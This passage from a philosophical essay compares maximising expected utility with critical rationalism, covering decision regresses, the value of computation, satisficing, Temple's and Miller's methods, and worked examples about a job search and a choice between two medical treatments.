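Masrani's own version of the regress concerns the inputs to the calculation. In Masrani's example, someone uses MEU to choose a drink for breakfast. They must first decide which drinks to consider, which consequences each might have (such as a burnt mouth), how probable each consequence is, what form their utility function takes and what utility to give each consequence. Only then can they pick the drink with the highest expected utility. If they used MEU for those five decisions too, each would require five more. Masrani concludes that some other process makes them,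 and that this process really determines the drink, since the last step follows mechanically from the rest. Computer programs that maximise expected utility escape the problem because people have made the earlier decisions for them.

Mauricio answered that people don't decide all these things, because they start with some values and credences they never chose. Masrani had challenged him to write down the probability of burning one's mouth on tea. Few people could give a figure, but many blow on hot tea without ever deciding how likely a burn is. In a later letter, Mauricio added that the regress arises only if one assumes that every decision needs an earlier one, and he didn't assume that.

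Masrani accepted this way out of the regress, but replied that MEU then depends on additional software. This is a fair point about how people decide, because a formula can't supply its own inputs. It does little to weaken the narrower claim that people should choose the option with the highest expected utility once they have the inputs. But the list of drinks is one of those inputs, and inborn credences don't explain how a new drink gets added to it.

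Mauricio's answer also applies to the friend's week. The friend may feel, without having calculated anything, that another week would help, and he can act on that feeling. This ends the regress even if the feeling is inaccurate.

### Can optimising undermine itself?

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that intelligent action can't always require intelligent planning beforehand, because the planning would need planning too. The economists Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser studied the same kind of regress in theories of optimisation in 1988, and *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (Mongin 2000) gives a simplified version of their model. Mongin thinks Ryle reached his conclusion too quickly, since an endless series isn't a fault in itself. Game theorists often assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end, and the assumption causes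 no trouble. For Mongin, a regress is harmless if every level from some point on yields the same recommendation, and vicious otherwise.

His example is a firm that chooses how much to produce according to the wage rate. It pays programmers at that same rate to work out the best output for each wage, but their calculation leaves out what they cost. A second calculation that includes this cost may give a different answer, but it leaves out its own cost, which only a third calculation can include.

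Mongin shows that the series may never settle. He assumes that a rule costs more to implement if it allows for more different decisions. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best output is 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. The best rule at the first level is then "Make 100 if wages are low and 60 if they are high". But if wages are low today, "Always make 100" leads to the same output and is cheaper to implement, and if they are high, the same is true of "Always make 60". At the second level, the firm should therefore use whichever of these simple rules suits today's wage. That policy also has two possible results, so at the third level the firm can replace it with a cheaper one, and these replacements can continue forever.

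This doesn't always matter, because the action can stay the same while the rule keeps changing. If "Always make 100" and "Always make 60" cost the same to implement, for example, the firm makes the same amount at every level. Mongin mentions that one could instead ask whether the decisions or the utilities approach a limit, though he finds that definition less plausible. The friend wants to know whether to quit, so settling on an action would be enough. In other cases, the costs do change the action. If a firm's programmers cost more than their advice is worth, the firm should guess how much to make.

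Mongin's wider objection is that a principle should still give the same answer when people apply it to their own use of it. He calls this reflective coherence. He compares optimisers who fail this test to people who try to bring about tolerance by killing the intolerant.

A defender of optimisation might reply that every decision principle has the same problem. Mongin answers with the routine "optimise up to some level, then keep the result at every higher level", which settles immediately. He admits that this routine may be grossly inefficient and that he is offering an argument, not an impossibility theorem. The routine passes his test only because the firm stops asking whether to recalculate, even though it might have done much better to stop one level earlier or later.

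### Lipman's complete list

Savage also wrote in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. This is because the theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to a paradox.

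*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with this question. In one of its examples, a person can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person can see the number, so in a sense they already know what the prize is, but they haven't worked it out. Lipman treats them as uncertain between two states, one of which is logically impossible, and computation as a way to rule that one out.

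Besides choosing between the two prizes, they can now try to compute the answer. They may not know how hard that would be or whether their calculator can do it, so they could first buy a book of algorithms. Each round of new options brings new uncertainty, which brings more options for resolving it.

Lipman asks whether this can ever produce a complete list, one that includes every available way of resolving the person's uncertainty about the items on it. In general, no finite number of rounds is enough. Even the options from all the finite rounds together leave some out, such as a plan to do one computation from the first round, then one from the second, and so on without end, because that plan doesn't belong to any finite round. Lipman therefore uses the transfinite numbers of set theory to continue past the finite rounds, and proves that eventually another round adds nothing. The proof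 requires a limit on how many aspects of the person's uncertainty a single computation can reveal, but that limit can be infinite.

Once the list is complete, the person chooses the option that looks best to them. Lipman sees no reason why anyone would do otherwise. He traces this idea to Popper, who wrote that we try to make sense even of a lunatic's behaviour by supposing that he does what seems best given how he sees his situation.

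Lipman answers Savage with a theorem showing that an economist can allow for the cost of thinking without contradiction. The theorem is much less useful to a person wondering whether to stop. The economist, not the person, goes through the rounds, and Lipman proves that a complete list exists without showing how to construct it. He also takes as given the person's "gut-level" view, meaning how good each option looks before they have thought about it. The friend's feeling that another week would help is part of that view, so the model assumes it rather than explaining it. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

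A more important limit of the theorem for option generation is that Lipman fixes the possible actions at the start. Everything he adds is a way of finding out which of them is best. If part-time work wasn't among the friend's original actions, no number of rounds would add it. Mongin's firm also starts with a fixed set of decisions.

### The value of a computation

People who write programs to play games need a stopping rule that works, since a program can nearly always examine more positions. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each step of computation as an action with a cost and an expected benefit. In its simplest form, the value of a computation c is

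VOC(c) = E[maxₐ EU(a, after c)] − maxₐ EU(a, now) − cost(c)

Here a ranges over the available actions, and E averages over the possible results of the computation. The program takes the expected value of its best action after computing, then subtracts the value of its best action now and the utility lost by computing. For the friend's week this gives (0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 80) − 55 − 2 = 5.5, the same as before. A computation can also be valuable without producing a new option, if it shows that the move the program was about to make would lose the game.

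The formula ignores any computation that could follow the first step. The full value of that step depends on the value of every step that might come after it, and working that out could take longer than choosing the move. CogSci Summaries' notes on Russell and Wefald's book describe two simplifying assumptions. A meta-greedy program considers only single steps of computation, not longer sequences. Under the single-step assumption, the program values each step as if it had to act immediately afterwards.

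We can see why the second assumption matters by splitting the friend's week in two. Suppose he needs the first half to work out what is wearing him out, and can look for a remedy only in the second half. Each half lowers his utility by 1. The first half produces no new option, so its single-step value is −1, and by that measure he shouldn't start. But the whole week is still worth 5.5.

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the assumption untenable in general, but they used it in a program for the board game Othello. They played the program against alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Both programs judged positions in the same way, and theirs won soundly while examining significantly fewer positions. A rough estimate of whether to keep thinking can therefore be well worth making.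 Later researchers have mostly taken similar shortcuts. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent studies assume greedy or approximate solutions to the problem of choosing computations, or keep to problems with few states.

In Othello the rules determine every legal move, and a programmer can collect statistics on how often further search changes the choice. The friend has no rules that determine the options and no such statistics. The program also doesn't calculate whether to calculate the value of its computations, because its programmers have already decided that it should. Masrani said this is how computers avoid the regress.

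### Good enough

Herbert Simon proposed a stopping rule that needs no estimate of what further search would bring. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, the least they would be satisfied with, and takes the first option that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing. He added that people tend to raise the level when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find.

Suppose the friend sets his level at 70. Quitting is worth 55 and staying 50, so he keeps looking. If he then thinks of the option worth 80, he takes it. He doesn't ask how likely he was to find it. He doesn't need exact utilities either, as long as he can tell whether an option is good enough.

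The next table shows how he would do with different levels if each week of searching costs 2 and really does give him a 0.3 chance of finding the option worth 80.

| Aspiration level | What he does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Quits at once | 55 |
| 70 | Looks until he finds the option worth 80 | 73.3 |
| 70, falling by 3 after each fruitless week | Looks for up to five weeks, then quits | 70.3 |
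| 90 | Turns down the option worth 80 and never stops looking | Falls without limit |

With a fixed level of 70, he does as well as with his reservation value of 73.3 unless he finds an option worth an amount between the two. Using the fixed level, he would accept an option worth 72, although he could expect to gain another 1.3 by searching until he found the better one.

If there is nothing better to find, he would search forever with a fixed level of 70. If he lowers the level by 3 each week, it reaches 55 after five weeks and he quits, having lost 10 on the search. Lowering the level protects him without requiring him to estimate his chances, but he still has to choose how fast to lower it.

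The friend also has to choose the level of 70 somehow. He might base it on jobs he has had or on what people he knows have managed to arrange. The level then contains information about what he can expect to find, even though he never expresses it as a probability. If he picks the level arbitrarily, he does well only by luck, as the rows for 52 and 90 show.

Satisficing doesn't remove the regress, since a satisficer can always ask whether 70 is the right level. But he can apply the same standard to that question and answer that 70 is good enough. An optimiser has to find the best level, or the best amount of effort to spend finding it, so he has a reason to continue where a satisficer can stop. Mongin notes that Simon said nothing about the regress, and attributes this to Simon's greater interest in describing how people decide than in justifying it.

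### How long to criticise

Masrani's critical rationalist also has a stopping rule. They repeat the cycle of creating and criticising options "in rough proportion to how important the decision is". A decision is presumably important when choosing well rather than badly makes a big difference. If so, the rule already requires an estimate of value, namely how much there is to gain from a better option, but it doesn't account for how likely the person is to find one.

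Suppose the friend also has a serious illness with two known treatments, and researchers have spent decades looking for a third without success. His health matters more to him than his job, so by Masrani's rule he should spend more time trying to invent treatments than rearranging his working week. A critical rationalist would sensibly object that the friend is very unlikely to succeed where the researchers failed, but this objection is itself an estimate of his chances.

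The instruction therefore implicitly relies on an estimate of the value of looking for more options. That estimate can be rough and need not be a number, but the friend didn't need an exact number for the expected-utility calculation either. Mauricio's own advice, to generate options until one reaches "seriously diminishing returns", is no more precise than Masrani's.

Masrani doesn't claim to escape the regress, since people can criticise any criticism. Elliot Temple, who posted on LessWrong as curi, makes the stronger claim in *Popperian Decision making* that regresses disappear once people stop trying to justify their ideas. For example, someone who gives a theory a probability of 99.999% has to ask whether that figure is right, and if they answer with another probability, they have to ask the same about that one.

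People who give up on justification no longer have to rest every idea on another, but their time is still limited. Temple says they are done for now when one idea is left and nobody wants to look for more ideas or criticisms. (If they are stuck and need an answer, he advises them to lower their aims.) But people can lose interest too early. Whether they want to continue depends on the same kind of unexplained feeling that Mauricio relied on.

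One commenter complained that Temple had put everything important into the word "criticize". The commenter imagined two computer programs, one that objects to every idea that doesn't contain exactly five e's and one that objects to every idea that isn't on blue paper. Together they could follow Temple's steps and would settle on the first idea on blue paper with five e's. People are much better critics than that, but they too rely on a sense of what counts as a good criticism and when they have heard enough.

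### Checking the stopping point

No finite agent can check every decision to stop. If each check takes at least a minute, a person can make at most 1,440 in a day, and won't have checked their last decision to stop. Mongin suggests that the stages might get shorter and shorter, so that infinitely many fit into a finite time, but human thoughts don't seem to speed up like that. Everyone therefore makes some decision to stop that they haven't checked, whichever theory they follow. If Masrani objects to MEU on these grounds, the objection also applies to his own procedure, and Mauricio can't use it against critical rationalism either.

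People can still examine their stopping points afterwards and change their habits, but this is hard because stopping too soon is less noticeable than searching too long. If the friend searches for ten weeks and finds nothing, he knows what he lost by searching. If he quits today, he may never learn that another week would have led him to part-time work. Someone who learns only from mistakes they notice will therefore tend to stop too soon. The architect with the 40 commissions avoided this problem by always sketching further after she had an acceptable design, so she found out what she would have missed.

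## Choosing among the options that remain

A person who stops looking may still have several good options and be able to take only one. Critical rationalists have written much less about this choice than about creating options, and they disagree about it.

Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments by this evening. Treatment A works for 60% of patients like her and brings a benefit of 100. Treatment B works for 90% and brings a benefit of 50. Either one does nothing if it fails. She can't have both, there is no time to look for a third, and nobody has found a fault in either. (These are invented figures, but suppose they come from large trials.)

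If the benefits are utilities, she should choose A under MEU, because 0.6 × 100 = 60 and 0.9 × 50 = 45. If they are months of extra life, she first has to decide what the months are worth to her. B is better if she values 50 extra months more than two-thirds as highly as 100, since 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6. She might well do so if 50 months would be enough to see her children finish school. The calculation reduces her decision to this one comparison, which she has to make herself but can make before the evening.

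### Temple's five steps

Elliot Temple set out a different method in *Popperian Decision making* in 2011, and presented it as Popper and Deutsch's solution with small improvements of his own. It has five steps:

1. Suggest ideas. Anyone can suggest anything, and it doesn't matter where an idea came from.
2. Criticise them. Again there are no restrictions. Even "I don't understand this" counts, because the idea should have been clearer.
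3. Reject every idea that someone has criticised. This applies only to that exact idea, so a version without the fault counts as a new one.
4. If exactly one idea is left, and nobody wants to go back to the earlier steps, act on it.
5. If several are left, reject them all. If none is left, think of more or aim lower.

The fifth step is unusual. When several ideas survive, Temple criticizes them all for not explaining what was wrong with their rivals, as a good enough idea would have. They all fail, so a tie always leaves no surviving ideas.

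Someone with time can then keep guessing and criticising, but anyone who needs an answer now has to accept a worse one. Some answers, such as a cure for cancer, can't be produced in five minutes. Temple suggests a new proposal of the form "I need to do something, so I will do A". The existing criticisms don't refute it, because it doesn't include the claim that A is better than its rivals. Anyone who finds a fault in it repeats the steps, expecting less each time. A person who is completely stuck can do the first thing that comes to mind, unless doing nothing would be better.

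The patient's two treatments are tied, so she rejects both. The deadline rules out new ideas, so she lowers her aims and thinks, "I have to take something, so I'll take A." But she could have thought the same about B. If she considers both proposals, she has another tie, and if she considers only one, her treatment depends on which occurs to her first. The method does get her treated by the evening, which is better than endless deliberation. But it would still leave the choice to chance if A worked for 89% of patients, when almost anyone would take A.

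Temple would presumably say that in that case somebody would object to B, since it halves the benefit for one more chance in a hundred. His second step allows that objection, but the objection is itself a comparison of benefits and chances. The method therefore gives a sensible answer here only if someone makes the kind of comparison that MEU requires.

### Expected value as a criticism

Masrani explicitly allows such comparisons, since he counts a low expected utility as a criticism. Suppose the patient's doctor tells her that B's expected benefit is 15 lower than A's. By Temple's third step, she rejects B and takes A. But her sister points out that A is four times as likely as B to leave her with nothing. This is also true, so she has to reject A as well.

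To get further, she has to criticise one of the criticisms. The doctor could answer that the calculation already includes the risk of ending up with nothing, because it counts each failure as zero. This is a good answer if the benefits are measured in utilities, which already reflect how much she minds each outcome. If the benefits are measured in months of life, her sister may have the better argument.

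Suppose she decides that an option fails whenever another has a higher expected utility. Then only the option with the highest expected utility can survive, and she will choose as a maximiser would. Critical rationalism may still have helped her find the options and question the numbers, but it adds nothing to the final choice.

If the patient accepts the calculation as a criticism only in some cases, she has to know which ones. Masrani accepts it where the actions and utilities are clear and there are many trials. A hospital with 1,000 such patients meets that condition, and can expect a total benefit of about 60,000 from A and 45,000 from B. But the patient will have the treatment only once, so she doesn't meet it. The hospital then has a criticism of B that none of its patients can use, even if they all value the outcomes the same way. Masrani could correctly reply that the hospital can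 be nearly sure of its total while the patient can't be sure of her own outcome, but ignoring the calculation won't make her any surer.

### Pass or fail

Temple's later work, which he calls Critical Fallibilism, restricts what counts as a criticism. In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, he argues that a criticism should contradict the claim that an idea will achieve its purpose. If we accept the criticism, we can't consistently think that the idea will work. He compares such an idea to an aeroplane that has many good features but can still crash because of one mistake in its engine.

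Temple gives the example of buying a house. Attractive kitchen worktops and a large garden count in its favour, but someone can accept that and still decide not to buy it. If the buyer needs at least four bedrooms and a commute of under 15 minutes, having only three bedrooms rules the house out. This criticism is decisive only because the buyer has said what the house is for. Temple therefore evaluates an idea together with a purpose and a context. For example, a McDonald's burger may be a good lunch but fail as a gluten-free lunch.

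Temple deals with decisions that involve many factors in the same way. People often score each option on factors such as price, size and location, then add up the scores. Temple thinks there is generally no correct rate for converting one factor into another. He would instead ask whether an option is good enough on each factor, and reject it if it fails on any of them. This is like multiplying ones and zeros, where a single zero makes the product zero. He considers it an advantage that small changes in the data seldom change the verdict.

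He has also changed his advice about ties. He now says that if several ideas would work, people can use any of them or choose a more ambitious purpose. He still has methods for narrowing them to one, but says they are often not worth the effort. This improves on the 2011 rule, which treated having two adequate options as a failure.

The next table applies decisive criticism to the patient's choice, with several purposes she might have.

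| Her purpose | Treatment A | Treatment B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest expected benefit | Passes (60) | Fails (45) | A |
| At least an 80% chance of some benefit | Fails (60%) | Passes (90%) | B |
| At least an even chance of a benefit of 75 | Passes (60%) | Fails (0%) | A |
| At least an even chance of a benefit of 40 | Passes (60%) | Passes (90%) | Either, or aim higher |
| At least an 80% chance of a benefit of 75 | Fails (60%) | Fails (0%) | Neither, so aim lower |

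Each criticism in the table is decisive for its purpose, but they don't all favour the same treatment, so the patient has to choose a purpose before she can choose a treatment. To choose between the first two purposes, she must decide how much benefit she would give up for a better chance of getting some, which is the question she faced under MEU.

Temple could reply that people often know what they need. If the patient only wants to be well enough to travel to a wedding, and a benefit of 40 would be enough, then the extra benefit from A is of no use to her, and she should take B because it is more likely to make her well enough to go. But MEU also favors B, since success with either treatment is worth the same to her and only the chances differ. A threshold works like a utility function with two values, one for meeting the threshold and one for falling short.

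Thresholds describe a person's needs accurately when all that matters is whether a limit is met, as when someone has to catch a plane. They are less accurate when every bit more is better, as with relief from pain. A buyer who insists on living within 15 minutes of work would have to reject a house 16 minutes away, however cheap it is. Most buyers would reconsider the limit instead, which requires comparing a minute's travel with a sum of money.

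One reader of Temple's essay argued that weighing is unavoidable because a contradiction between two claims shows that at least one is false, but not which one. The reader also thought that no criticism could be decisive, since someone might always find an answer to it. Temple replied that by "decisive" he meant enough to settle an issue for now, and that weighing is only one way to choose between contradictory claims.

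He is right about the word, since people can reach a conclusion without claiming certainty. Whether they need to weigh conflicting claims depends on what they can check. If an estate agent lists four bedrooms and the buyer counts three, the buyer can count again without weighing anyone's word. But if two doctors disagree about whether treatment A works for 60% or 40% of patients, and the patient can't investigate before the evening, she has to judge which doctor is more likely to be right.

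### Miller on ignorance, uncertainty and risk

In *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, Miller (2007) blames two mistakes for critical rationalism's lack of a developed account of such choices. The first is to suppose that people act on scientific theories, and so could decide what to do by deciding which theory to prefer. Miller thinks that theories serve to eliminate proposals for action, which people have to come up with in some other way. Miller (2014) adds that having more unrefuted scientific laws leaves people with fewer courses of action, because each law rules some out.

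The second mistake is to tell people to do whatever is appropriate to their situation as they see it. This is good advice when their knowledge rules out all but one course of action, which rarely happens. Miller distinguishes three situations in which they need more guidance than this.

He calls the first ignorance. No proposal has survived criticism, so the only thing to do is to produce new ones and try them.

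In the second case, which Miller calls uncertainty, one proposal has survived serious criticism and there are others that nobody has criticised properly. His example is treating a headache with either aspirin or macaroons made of mackerel and marmalade. Most people would prefer aspirin because it has worked before, but to Miller this looks horribly like induction, the inference from past cases to future ones that Popper rejected. Critical rationalism gives us no reason to reject either remedy until someone criticises the macaroons. Miller's solution is to do so, and he suspects that what we know about biochemistry already rules them out.

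This solution relies on the alternative being absurd. If competent chemists have designed a new headache drug that nobody has tested, biochemistry may provide no objection to it. Miller also recommends choosing proposals whose unwanted effects people can undo, because some practical mistakes are irreversible, whereas scientists can guess boldly and drop the guesses that fail. This gives us a criticism of the new drug, which might do permanent harm, even if aspirin's past success proves nothing. But to decide how seriously to take that criticism, we have to judge how likely the harm is.

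Miller calls the third situation risk. People have tested all the options thoroughly and know how often each succeeds. Suppose aspirin cures 99% of headaches and macaroons cure 2%. Miller asks whether taking the macaroons would be irrational, and finds this hard to answer. Someone with frequent headaches would do better with aspirin in the long run, but that doesn't help with a decision they will make only once. If aspirin always worked, we could deduce that it will work today, but we can't deduce this from the fact that it usually works. Today's headache may be one of the 2% that macaroons would cure.

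He then offers a tentative answer based on insurance. A traveller who insures a suitcase can plan as if it will arrive, because the insurer will pay if it doesn't. In principle she could also insure against its arrival and plan as if it will get lost. Since most suitcases arrive, the first policy is much cheaper. A prudent person who wants something definite to plan on will therefore assume the more frequent outcome.

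By this reasoning, the patient should assume that each treatment will work, and take A because 100 is more than 50. But she should then also take A if its benefit were only 51, accepting a much lower chance of success for one extra unit of benefit. This happens because she has ignored the cost of the insurance. The next table shows the result if the benefits were sums of money and she could insure them at a fair price, one at which the insurer breaks even on average.

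| Treatment | Benefit | Fair premium against failure | What she is sure to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 60 |
| A, if it brought only 51 | 51 | 0.4 × 51 = 20.4 | 30.6 |
| B | 50 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 45 |

The last column is the expected value of each treatment. When we include the premium, Miller's argument becomes one for maximising expected value. It applies even to someone who chooses only once, because the insurer deals with many cases. But it works only for losses that money can make good. Miller notes that a missing suitcase is more than a financial loss, and no insurance policy can restore the patient's health. He admitted to "grave doubts" about the argument and asked his audience to explain what was wrong with it.

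Miller (2009), in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, proposes replacing MEU altogether and argues that the decision-maker should try to maximise actual utility. They guess which course of action would turn out best, follow it, and make another guess if they discover they were wrong. Miller accepts that a theorem like Savage's may allow us to describe such a person as maximising expected utility, but he thinks they are following a different and more intelligent strategy.

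This is good advice for a headache, since someone whose first remedy fails can try another an hour later, but the patient has only one guess. A would be better than B whenever it works, which is 60% of the time, so she is more likely to be right if she guesses A. But this would still be true if A's benefit were 51, so picking the option most likely to win can be as bad a rule as ignoring the premium. Miller doesn't recommend that rule, but he doesn't give her another way to choose.

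In 2014, Miller still described these choices as perhaps the most difficult question for his view. It is common sense to prefer a tested option to an untested one and, other things being equal, the option that has succeeded more often. Miller asked whether a follower of Popper should endorse these judgements, but said only that he had hesitantly begun to answer the question elsewhere.

### Chances that belong to the world

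Max Albert, the economist whose defence of critical rationalism started one of the LessWrong debates, gives a more definite answer for cases of risk. In *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory*, he distinguishes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which takes probabilities as given, from subjective expected utility theory, in which the probabilities are the person's own credences. He connects the first with propensities. A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six, and it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Albert thinks that people who accept propensities would agree, at least in simple problems, that following von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is in their own interest. He thinks the same claim about subjective expected utility seems false.

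On this view, the patient should take A if 0.6 and 0.9 are propensities and the benefits are utilities. If 0.6 and 0.9 are a doctor's hunches about two new treatments, the arithmetic is the same, but Albert does not claim that following it is in her interest. This distinction keeps Masrani's objection to numbers that nobody has measured but drops his requirement of many trials.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms also give an answer to Miller's question about macaroons, and it doesn't depend on long-run results. We can picture each remedy as a draw from 100 tickets. With aspirin, 99 tickets are for a cure, and with macaroons only 2 are. The macaroon draw is therefore the aspirin draw with a headache in place of a cure on 97 tickets. The independence axiom implies that replacing a prize with a worse one can't improve a gamble, so nobody who prefers a cure to a headache should prefer the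 macaroons.

Miller can't consistently object that the axiom is unjustified, because his own standards require only that there be no good criticism of it. The usual criticism comes from Allais's gambles, in which people give up some chance of a large prize to be certain of a smaller one. Someone who takes the macaroons, by contrast, gives up most of their chance of a cure and gets nothing in return. A critical rationalist can therefore keep the part of the axiom that rules out taking the macaroons, even if Allais's gambles refute the rest. The patient would need more of the axiom to choose between her treatments, because neither is simply the other with worse prizes.

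It is harder to say when a number is a propensity. A trial shows what share of its patients a treatment helped, but this patient's chance may depend on her age, her genes and her other illnesses. In his 2009 paper, Miller objects that hardly any stable propensities exist where people make real decisions, because propensities depend on nearly everything that happens, including the decisions. If he is right, Albert's argument applies to roulette and perhaps, as an approximation, to well-studied medicines, but not to the man who thought he had a 50% chance of finding better work. That man still has to decide, and he can learn from Albert's distinction only which theory not to rely on.

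### Is surviving criticism a reason?

Two of the objections to Temple's method concern things it doesn't explain. The commenter who imagined two programs with absurd standards of criticism concluded that the real theory of knowledge is whatever lets people tell good criticisms from bad ones, which Temple hadn't described. Another commenter wanted an account precise enough to program into a computer.

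In the discussion under *Popperian Decision making*, Temple agreed that an artificial intelligence would need parts that produce guesses, produce criticisms and evaluate the criticisms. He added that people have these parts built in, so someone explaining the method to adults doesn't need to explain how the parts work. He also denied that any procedure could lead automatically to rational beliefs.

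This is a reasonable defence of the method as advice, but it leaves out the most important part of an account of how to choose between surviving options. The patient's decision depended on whether "B has the lower expected benefit" was a better criticism than "A is more likely to leave you with nothing", and the five steps don't help her judge that. MEU also depends on judgements it doesn't explain, but it at least identifies the one she has to make, which is whether the smaller benefit is worth two-thirds of the larger.

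The other objection is that surviving criticism is just another kind of justification. Temple tells people to act on the sole survivor because it is the only idea without a known fault, which sounds like a reason in its favour. Temple holds that this gives no indication of whether the idea is true or will succeed, and that we simply prefer an idea we don't know to be wrong to one we do. He doesn't much mind if people call the survivor "justified", as long as they don't expect the word to provide any further support. This is a good reply when only one idea survives. When two survive, it explains why we should prefer either of them to the rejected ideas, but not how to choose between them.

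Miller holds that good reasons for a belief or an action don't exist, that they would be useless if they did, and that people can think and act rationally without them, using only arguments. The Czech philosopher Vladimír Havlík disputes this in *David Miller a racionalita bez „dobrých důvodů“?* (2018). He accepts that all scientific knowledge is conjecture, but denies that people therefore have no good reasons for their decisions. A good reason, in his sense, can make an action the most sensible one available without guaranteeing that it will succeed. He adds that an argument becomes someone's reason once they act on it.

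Havlík also argues that Popper supports his position. In 1972 Popper wrote that nobody can rely on any theory for practical purposes, but that it is rational to prefer the best-tested one as a basis for action. He later contrasted positive reasons, which would justify believing that a theory is true, with critical reasons, which only defend preferring it to its rivals in the present state of the discussion. The philosopher Alan Musgrave similarly distinguishes reasons for accepting a theory provisionally from reasons for its truth. He calls Miller's version of critical rationalism irrationalism in disguise.

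Miller's own advice amounts only to avoiding any proposal that hasn't survived criticism as well as others have. Havlík objects that someone could then always act on the least-tested unrefuted proposals, and that Miller could only answer "Why not?" One could reply that Miller's advice does exclude a barely tested proposal, because it hasn't survived criticism as well as a thoroughly tested one. But Miller declined to reject the untested macaroons on that ground in his Oxford lecture, which suggests that Havlík has read him correctly.

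Havlík admits that logic alone can't provide more than Miller's negative advice. He thinks rational people also use past experience, which means assuming that nature will go on behaving in much the same way. Without that assumption, he argues, there would be no point in discussing rational action. Miller would call this induction, but a critical rationalist could treat the assumption as one more conjecture that nobody has refuted, and this would be enough for preferring aspirin to the untested macaroons.

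Both of the patient's treatments have survived thorough testing, so she has a good reason in Havlík's sense to prefer either of them to an untested one, but that isn't enough for her to choose between them. A would help her more and B is more likely to help, so she also has a good reason to take each. She still has to decide which of those reasons is better.

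## Standard or method: what each theory is for

Masrani claims that critical rationalism "entirely subsumes" MEU, because a low expected utility is one criticism among others. Mauricio claims that MEU "entirely encapsulates" critical rationalism, because criticising is an act that can have a high expected utility.

The two claims are compatible, although they sound contradictory, because they are about different things. Masrani describes a method, which can include a calculation as one of its steps. Mauricio describes a standard for judging what people do, which includes following a method. Similarly, a cook can judge a recipe by how the soup tastes, even if tasting the soup is one of the recipe's steps.

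### A proposed settlement

Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for what makes a decision good whether or not anyone can apply it directly, from a decision procedure, which is a method a person follows to decide. Someone who had previously debated with Masrani used these terms in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post announcing one of his 2021 essays. The commenter held that MEU is correct as a criterion but terrible as a procedure, and that Masrani kept proposing better procedures without proposing another criterion. The commenter later marked the comment as no longer endorsed.

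The comment compares deciding to climbing a mountain. Altitude is a good measure of a climber's success, but "go higher" is poor guidance on a rock face, and constantly thinking about altitude would be distracting. It still helps to glance at the summit now and then when choosing a route.

This distinction explains some of the examples in the 2020 letters. Masrani offered Deep Blue, the computer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov, as an alternative to MEU because it chose its moves by a deterministic procedure. But it is an alternative only as a procedure, since a team choosing between two versions of the program would still pick the one they expected to win more often.

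The two men also disagreed about Tim Minto, one of the most successful forecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. Minto knew Bayes' theorem but never used it in hundreds of updated forecasts. Tetlock called him a Bayesian who doesn't use Bayes' theorem, and Masrani answered that forecasters like Minto are simply correcting their errors. Mauricio pointed to the best forecasters' low Brier scores, where lower is better. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Both men can be right, because Masrani was explaining how Minto produced his forecasts and Mauricio was explaining how anyone can tell that such forecasts are good.

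The commenter also argued that nobody can criticise a decision made under uncertainty without some premise about what makes such decisions good. A critical rationalist can accept this and still deny that the premise must be the same every time. The man wondering whether to quit his job needs rest and an income, so "you would still be worn out" is a good criticism of staying, and he needs no general theory to see that. The patient choosing between two treatments is in a harder position because her purpose doesn't settle which to choose, and MEU at least identifies the comparison she has to make.

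### How the exchange ended

Masrani and Mauricio's disagreement in 2020 roughly followed the distinction between a criterion and a procedure, though neither man used those words. Masrani, who cared more about what works in practice, wrote that he didn't think of critical rationalism as competing to be the best normative ideal. He wasn't persuaded by most of Mauricio's arguments for the ideal, and found them too far removed from how people decide to be worth examining in detail. He applied Miller's phrase about maximising "expected futility" to them.

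Mauricio replied that people's intuitions about risk contradict one another, so some of them must be wrong, and an ideal helps people find out which. He thought that people often fall short of the ideal, but will come closer if they know what it is and occasionally consult it. A critical rationalist should like this argument, because it recommends MEU as a source of criticism.

In his September 2020 note, Mauricio gave less weight to credences formed with little data, but he kept MEU and Bayesian updating as ideals. Where data are scarce, as with predictions about artificial general intelligence, he wanted people to start by giving equal weight to each possible outcome and to demand good evidence before moving far from that.

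This partly addresses Masrani's last complaint. Mauricio had earlier advised people to change their minds only a little in response to credences based on little information. Masrani feared that in practice this would amount to "believe in the experts you already believe in". The September note leaves people with fewer credences they can use when applying the standard, but it doesn't change the standard itself.

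### Does the standard exclude anything?

Under MEU, looking for options is right if and only if it has the highest expected utility. With the figures used earlier, the man should spend a week looking if he thinks he has more than an 8% chance of finding the better option, and otherwise he should quit today. An observer can explain his quitting by saying that his credence was 5%, or a year of searching by saying that it was 60% and never fell. Hodgson, an economist, considers it a weakness that people can make utility maximisation fit any set of events.

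Albert (1996), in *Bayesian learning and expectations formation*, claims to prove a strong version of this charge. Even if we know a person's utility function and everything they have observed, any betting strategy is rational given suitable prior credences (the credences the person started with). Bayesian rationality therefore doesn't rule out any sequence of future choices. Albert concludes that it is also useless as a normative theory, because it doesn't count any betting strategy as irrational.

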